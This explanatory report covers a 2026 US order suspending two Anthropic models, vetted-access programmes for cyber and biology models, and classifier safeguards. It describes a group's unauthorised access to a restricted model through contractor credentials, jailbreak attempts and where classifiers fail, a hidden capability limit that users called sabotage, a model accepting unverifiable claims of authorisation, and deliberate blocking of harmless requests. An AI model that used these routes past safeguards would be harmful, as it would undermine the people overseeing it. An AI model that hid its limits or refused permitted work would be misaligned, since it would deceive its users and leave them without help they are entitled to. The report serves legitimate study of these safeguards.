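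Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing whether it counts citizenship as evidence and what eligible emigrants can submit to prove where they live. Until it does, a Russian living in Auckland can't tell whether to support an appeal with a visa, a tenancy agreement or a letter from an employer.

### The June 2026 order

For eighteen days in June 2026, the American government required Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models by citizenship. Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

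On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend model access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. Because the directive applied by nationality rather than location, a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco head office would lose access, while an American in Paris would keep it, at least on paper.

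The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

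Anthropic's existing identity check was unsuitable for this purpose because it accepted driving licences, which foreign residents of the United States can also hold. It was also designed for a small share of users, while Anthropic described its model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking 200 million people at a million a day would have taken Persona 200 days. Anthropic might have readmitted Americans as they produced passports, but that would have helped only people with their own accounts.

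Many others use a model through software that their employer has connected to the API. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned companies that the order could apply to internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that sent requests to the models. A bank might have one API account used by 5,000 employees of 40 nationalities. Anthropic would know that a request came from the bank, but only the bank could tell which employee had made it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every such connection, work out which foreign staff and contractors could use it, and be ready to block it or switch to another model. It also warned that some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might be using Fable without having chosen it.

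Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic had chosen these organisations and already knew them, so they were much easier to manage than the general public. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access to both models was back. Fable returned to users worldwide with no nationality test, but Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit other Mythos partners, including some abroad.

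Fable returned after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in response to the reported jailbreak that had led to the order. Techzine had suggested that Anthropic's revised privacy policy might be a way to bring the models back by checking which users were foreign, but that policy took effect a week after Fable's return.

#### The probable legal basis

The government never published the order or said which law it relied on. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) in Just Security, an online journal of national security law. The act gives the Commerce Department its main authority over "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses.

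The act lets the department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. A letter can take effect without the months of consultation that a new regulation might need, which would explain how Anthropic went from no restriction to a complete one on a Friday evening.

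The order included foreigners in the United States, following an older idea in American export rules. These rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer from abroad who learns a controlled manufacturing process in a Texas factory, for example, can take the knowledge home without shipping anything. The rules exempt permanent residents and refugees with protected status. Because the order is secret, it is unclear whether it exempted them too.

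The idea fits a hosted model awkwardly. An engineer who sees a machine's design has received the technology, but someone who uses Fable never receives its weights. An answer that explains how to break into a computer system could count as technology in its own right, but the order also covered answers that clearly couldn't, such as help with a wedding speech. It is also unclear how a weakness in a model's cybersecurity safeguards relates to weapons of mass destruction, if the department was relying on its powers concerning such weapons. No court ruled on these questions before the government withdrew the controls.

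Whatever the exact basis, Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Just Security wrote that private letters were a familiar tool but that this one was unprecedented in breadth, because earlier letters had named specific buyers and this one excluded every foreigner.

#### The case for the order and the case against

The government cited national security but gave no public explanation, so the case for the order has to be inferred from the circumstances. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind safeguards. An official who heard, three days after the launch, that someone had bypassed those safeguards couldn't know how much more of the model's ability the method would unlock. Because a provider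 can restore access in a day, while the harm from an attack on a hospital can't be undone, stopping access first and investigating afterwards is a defensible response to that uncertainty.

Even so, nationality was a strange criterion to use. If the safeguards were failing, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, yet the order as written did not cover him, while it excluded a British security team trying to repair its own software. The best defence of the order is probably that export law gave the Commerce Department a power it could use that day, and that power applied to foreigners. If officials wanted the model withdrawn from everyone, they got that result, but only because Anthropic couldn't carry out the narrower instruction.

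Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence and the process. It said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed abilities that other companies' models already had. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest, argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a transparent, fair procedure based on technical facts.

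Its point about other models is the strongest of these. If foreigners could get the same help from a rival's chatbot, removing Fable did little to keep that help from them. The government could reply that it was worried about what the next jailbreak might expose, not what this one did.

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), said that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, because a company such as OpenAI might hesitate to release a model if an order could cost it billions. He said foreign customers might also turn to suppliers in their own countries, although he thought only China had a real alternative. Linthicum expected Anthropic and the administration to make peace within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later, but they took two weeks to make peace.

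Just Security raised the possibility that the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and no other developer received a similar order. The order also seemed inconsistent with the administration's record. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would scrap the Biden administration's AI export rule, saying the rule would stifle innovation. None of this proves a political motive, and the suspicion can't be tested while the order is secret. The department could have addressed it by publishing the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models faced the same treatment. But Just Security warned that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, one-off private orders may be the only tool the department has.

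## Vetted access to restricted models

Most controls on hosted models let people in unless the provider has a reason to refuse them. For a few models, providers give access only to people and organisations they have approved. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that the June export order covered.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them, which would help companies repair their own products but also help criminals break into other people's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system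 known for its security.

Project Glasswing was meant to give selected defenders the model before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and nine technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose these members itself, but open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

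Members could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

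On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

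Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't easily judge these choices. A few names have still become public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly. Smaller companies joined too, including the computer maker Oxide, which was using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own code, according to Spring's July announcement, *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026).

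### From invitation to application

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened its Mythos models to a much wider group by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers. The two higher tiers are for red teams, who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

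| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
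| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the newest version. An independent researcher with a paid account can therefore now apply for a more capable model than the one about 50 organisations had in April, although the lower tiers block more kinds of request.

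Applicants must pass Anthropic's identity check and describe their security work. Those seeking Red Team Access must also show that they do this kind of work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

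Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The applicant must show that it has permission to test systems such as power grids and explain which tasks it can't complete with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company by itself.

These checks are better at establishing who the testers are than what they are allowed to attack. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't describe contacting the owner of every target. A tester with strong credentials could still use the model to attack a system that belongs to someone else, and Anthropic would have to notice this from the requests.

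### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. It has two tiers above ordinary access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have a paid plan.

An individual must first turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and register a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the person signing in is holding it. The key's secret must be impossible to copy to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The applicant then verifies their identity, and OpenAI decides whether to approve them.

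The identity check establishes who applied, and the key makes it harder for someone else to use the account later. A criminal who tricks an approved researcher into revealing a password still can't sign in without the key. But a dishonest researcher can lend the key to a friend. Users who remove their only qualifying key can lose their approval and may have to verify their identity again.

For organisations, an administrator submits the application, which may cover the organisation's security expertise, planned work and the workspace it will use. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting organisations attest that their own sign-in systems resist phishing, rather than enrol each employee in Advanced Account Security, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic also relies on attestations for its tiers. Neither company explains how it checks them,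 and a careless organisation might attest to controls that it applies badly.

Approval takes effect only when the organisation turns Daybreak on for particular employees or API projects. The organisation must not resell access or build Daybreak into products that serve its customers. Otherwise a stranger could type a request into an approved company's app, and OpenAI would receive it as though it came from the company's security team.

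Vetting also matters less if the provider can't see what approved users do. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include this arrangement. An organisation that already has it must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised security model, and can send requests only from approved network addresses.

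Anthropic normally keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company is developing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible security customers can keep zero data retention if they already have it.

OpenAI's own verification process has had at least one technical fault. After correcting it, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts, apologised and invited the affected users to reapply. It hasn't disclosed how many accounts the fault affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

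#### What each tier unlocks

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and a separate model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI illustrated the differences with a published flaw in widely used web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that demonstrated the flaw, while the trusted-access version wrote it. When asked to try the program on a live website, the trusted-access version offered only defensive help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and reported a successful run against a test service.

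OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than the public model, GPT-5.5. Vetting for GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly let users do more with abilities the public model already had.

Daybreak now covers many more models, and the benefit of each tier depends on the model:

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
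| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in Red-approved organisations | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

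The older GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available only to customers who already had it.

An independent researcher approved for Blue therefore gets no extra freedom with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Anthropic lets the same person apply for its newest Mythos model but restricts what they can use it for. Anthropic's approach looks better for someone analysing malware, who needs a strong model but not permission to attack anything. OpenAI's approach is more cautious if its newest models could do serious damage even when used for tasks that look defensive.

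### Vetted access in biology

OpenAI and Anthropic run similar schemes for biologists, because a model that helps develop a vaccine might also help make a pathogen more dangerous. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove who they are and which organisation they represent, and to describe research that fits the organisation's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines, diagnosing disease and analysing genomes. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model.

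The terms cover risks from people inside the customer's organisation in more detail than OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak do. They call for ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse.

Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but still blocks answers associated with making weapons.

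Anthropic introduced vetted access for life scientists later. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, in August 2026 biologists and chemists could use its Opus models, but the more capable Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was also working with the US government to set up a scheme giving life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. That scheme is now the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

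Biology researchers are probably harder to vet than security testers. A security tester can provide a letter from the owner of the system being tested, but a virus such as influenza has no owner who can authorize work on it, so the provider has to judge whether a laboratory's purpose is legitimate and whether everyone with access shares it.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report of 21 April 2026. The group communicated through a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. It had used the model regularly since then and had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's findings, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

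The group appears to have had help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the guess drew on details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup involved in AI training.

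The Next Web attributed the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at an outside company that held access credentials. If this is right, those credentials probably worked for more models than the contractor's job required. Limiting them to specific models would have stopped the group even if it guessed the restricted model's address.

About two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that the group still had access and hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. The group said it acted out of curiosity. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this, because the evidence would be in the group's conversations with the model.

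Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment.

A week later, California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Citing public reports, it put the number of people at three, and it relayed Anthropic's account that the company had revoked their access and had no other concerns about access controls. The bulletin wrongly dates the model's release to 14 April, so its other details deserve some caution. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a full account of its investigation, including what the group asked the model to do and whether the company had noticed the group before Bloomberg contacted it.

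### What vetting a customer does not cover

Vetting an organisation gives the provider little information about each of its employees. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought China had probably obtained the model, but the only reason he gave was that a Discord group had done so.

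A calculation supports his point about numbers. Suppose 50 organisations each give 100 people access, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person does so is over 99 per cent. With 25 people at each organisation, it falls to about 71 per cent. Capping users at each organisation therefore helps, but admitting more organisations can cancel out the benefit.

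The Discord group, however, reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, so choosing Glasswing's members more carefully wouldn't have kept the group out. A provider also has to apply its rules to the companies that test its models, supply its training data or run its software, and to those companies' contractors.

Anthropic's current rules address some of these weaknesses. Organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access must attest that they run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. If an organisation exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. These rules apply to customers, and Anthropic hasn't published equivalent rules for its contractors.

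Network restrictions help when someone steals a credential and tries it from home. They help much less if the outsider works through the approved company's own system, because the request comes from an approved network. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule in biology has a similar weakness, since a customer can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. The provider therefore also needs to look for unusual activity among vetted users, such as an account at a data-labelling firm that suddenly starts searching browsers for flaws.

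### The case for admitting a few

The main argument for vetted access is that it gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, separately reported finding and fixing 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The fixes also protect Firefox users who have no access to the model.

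The 10,000 flaws are limited evidence of success, because many may still be unrepaired and nobody knows how many of them attackers would have found. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in June 2026 that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws but that its practical benefit in finding them was unclear. A few months' warning is still valuable to a company that needs weeks to test and distribute a repair.

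Vetting also helps with requests whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are legitimate. A bank's red team and a thief might both ask for a program that exploits the same flaw. A safety classifier given only the request must treat them alike, but a provider that knows who its customers are can help the bank and refuse the thief.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic's choice of members also affects competition between them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had the model from the start. A rival that had to wait until October could reasonably complain that Anthropic had given them an advantage, even if Anthropic chose them only because they protect many customers.

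Anthropic sells its own security software, which worsens the conflict of interest. By August, Enterprise customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Other companies need Anthropic's approval for each product or service they build with their verified access, and can't yet offer one that lets customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic has a good safety reason for this rule, but it also benefits from limiting its competitors.

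Toh and Jain argue that developers shouldn't make these decisions alone. They consider letting developers assign models to access tiers, which is quick but lacks independent verification, and setting thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slow. They prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the criteria for each tier and the evidence required. Anthropic has itself suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

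*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study covered policies on severe risks in general, not decisions about individual customers, but a company with no independent check on its severe-risk policies is unlikely to have one on its customer decisions.

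An independent body might take months to approve a hospital that Anthropic can now approve in days, and large companies would lobby it too. A reasonable compromise would be to let providers decide under published criteria, and let an outside body hear appeals and audit a sample of their decisions. Anthropic's October rules supply the criteria, but a rejected applicant can only reapply to Anthropic, after a seven-day wait.

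### Small defenders and foreign allies

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview then. Giving priority to organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people makes sense when places are scarce, but it means a town council or a rural clinic would be among the last to get access.

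Smaller defenders benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software they use. But they still have to install the fixes, and Microsoft will not find the flaws in, for example, a clinic's own appointment system. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that Anthropic offered American state, local and tribal governments credits and training for its public models but not for Mythos.

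The October expansion partly addresses this objection. A small security team can now apply for Defense Access and expect a decision in about two days. An organisation with no security staff gains much less, because it has nobody to use the model or check the results.

Foreign defenders also had to wait for access. All eleven named launch partners are American. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that joined in June. German and American hospitals may run the same software, so delaying German access protected Americans only if wider access would have made a leak more likely.

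Allied countries still depend on American decisions. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, and its export order in June showed that it could interrupt access altogether. So even a fully qualified German grid operator, for example, can't be sure of keeping a tool it has built into its defences. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

### Access for independent evaluators

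Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities need different access from a company repairing its own software, because they need to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed, preferably before release. A security researcher approved for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access can experiment on their own machines, but some safeguards stay on and the provider has already decided to release the model.

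The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. The paper proposed three levels of access to clarify what "appropriate" access means.

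| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Question it, including a version without training to refuse harmful requests; read its reasoning; turn off safety classifiers | Also train it further and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Also inspect and alter its internal calculations |
| Information about testing | Brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full internal reports |
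| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access helps because evaluators who only question a model can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. With the probabilities available at level 2, the evaluator can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model's safety training has hidden.

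Evaluators could leak or misuse what they receive. A version of Mythos that never refuses would be more dangerous than the one that reached the Discord group, and word probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, using temporary accounts and recording what evaluators do. They consider level 2 achievable now, but nobody had yet tried level 3 with outside evaluators on a closed model.

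Their view of current practice comes from public information, so some evaluators may already have better access than it suggests. Government testers do get more access than most. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government institutes early versions of its classifiers, in which they found a range of weaknesses. With the same access, a university team could check a company's claims independently of both the company and governments, although the company would still choose which team to admit.

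## One model with different safeguards for different users

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Only vetted customers can use Mythos, while Fable is public and has extra safeguards on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects.

Anthropic can lift these safeguards one subject at a time. At the launch on 9 June 2026, members of Project Glasswing received the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

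Anthropic gives the public the same model with safeguards on a few subjects, instead of training a weaker one, so a novelist or an accountant can use nearly everything a Glasswing member can. More than 95 per cent of early Fable sessions triggered no safeguards, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

### Why a jailbreak is a failure of access control

With most chatbots, a jailbreak gets around a content rule that applies to every user. For example, the provider doesn't want anyone to have instructions for making a nerve agent.

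Fable's safeguards also block work that Anthropic allows other customers to do. A tester with Red Team Access may use a Mythos model to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, but Fable blocks the same request. Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It expects to keep blocking it on Fable "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

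A Fable user who gets past the safeguards therefore gains some of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, without an identity check, a client reference or a limit on colleagues' access. The user needs only a jailbreak and an ordinary account, whereas the Discord group that got into Mythos Preview needed a contractor's credentials.

The model's own training is a poor substitute for these safeguards, because the model can't check who is typing, and a thief can claim to work for the bank as easily as the bank's tester can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

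### What the classifiers read

Safety classifiers account for most of the difference between Fable and Mythos. They check answers as well as requests, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens conversations in two stages. First, a small program called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained for this task. The results from both stages determine whether to block the conversation.

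This arrangement presumably saves money, because the slower second check runs on only a small part of the traffic. It also means the second model cannot correct the probe's misses.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. It also added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

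Long tasks are hard to judge early on. The first steps of an attack on a browser, for example, may look like ordinary debugging. Anthropic tested the classifiers on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. In the cybersecurity tests Anthropic described at launch, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, so work done before a block may be worth little to an attacker. However, nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

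### What they block

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The last column describes what it intended for Fable 5 after the model's return in July.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block |
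| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, studying for a security qualification | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The distinction between the two kinds of flaw-finding is hard to apply. A classifier can detect a request to look for flaws, but it can't easily predict whether the search will turn up a flaw that only Fable could find. Anthropic wants to permit the ordinary kind because defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds and reports a flaw.

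Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier models. The last one targets tasks such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a large model, and Anthropic expects it not to affect most AI research.

#### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin works like the cautious cut-offs in age checks, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests.

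The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because one that moves the boundary slightly may unblock only requests that Anthropic would have been willing to answer.

Harmless users probably experience most of the interruptions, because they far outnumber attackers. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch, but Anthropic warns on its help page that people doing routine cybersecurity work should expect frequent interruptions, so the overall rate understates how often the safeguards affect them.

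Outsiders can measure some of these errors by asking plainly harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice academic questions, using Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. Its main caveat, which applies to any hosted classifier, is that the provider can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so a measured rate may soon be out of date.

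### The hand-over to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the system sends it to an Opus model instead (Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. If the classifier wrongly blocks a student's biology question, the student still gets a competent answer rather than a refusal.

Software connected through the API, by contrast, receives a refusal by default, with a category explaining the reason, and its developer must arrange any switch to another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to plan for refusals, retries on another model and new billing rules. Without this planning, an automated coding job could stop halfway through.

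Anthropic launched Fable with a hidden limit on its usefulness for some AI research, and researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had dropped the secrecy. Requests affected by the limit now go to an Opus model, and users can see when this happens. A hidden limit gives attackers less information about what triggers it, but honest researchers can't tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the limit had made the model less useful.

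The hand-over protects the public only to the extent that the substitute is less dangerous. Anthropic compared the unrestricted model with Opus 4.8 on several cybersecurity tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average number of 16 steps towards a working exploit | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model found a flaw and gained at least some ability to alter memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
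| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced at the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Mythos is far better at turning a flaw into a working attack but only slightly better at reproducing a known flaw from a description. An attacker would therefore gain much more from a jailbreak that lets the model build working attacks than from one that lets it reproduce known flaws.

### The June test case

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours, they found none that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. Another partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none.

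However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a jailbreak with wide effects in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. This suggests that the result of the 1,000 hours is a better guide to how the safeguards hold against the average bounty hunter than against a highly skilled team. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and restart whenever the classifiers blocked it. The company reported no successes on complex, realistic tasks, which implies that the attacker sometimes succeeded on simpler ones.

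Within days of the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The Amazon report, which led to the government's 12 June order and the shutdown that followed, also raised the question of what should count as a jailbreak.

#### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The researchers found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The classifiers were supposed to block this kind of output.

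Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. All eight of the less capable models it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

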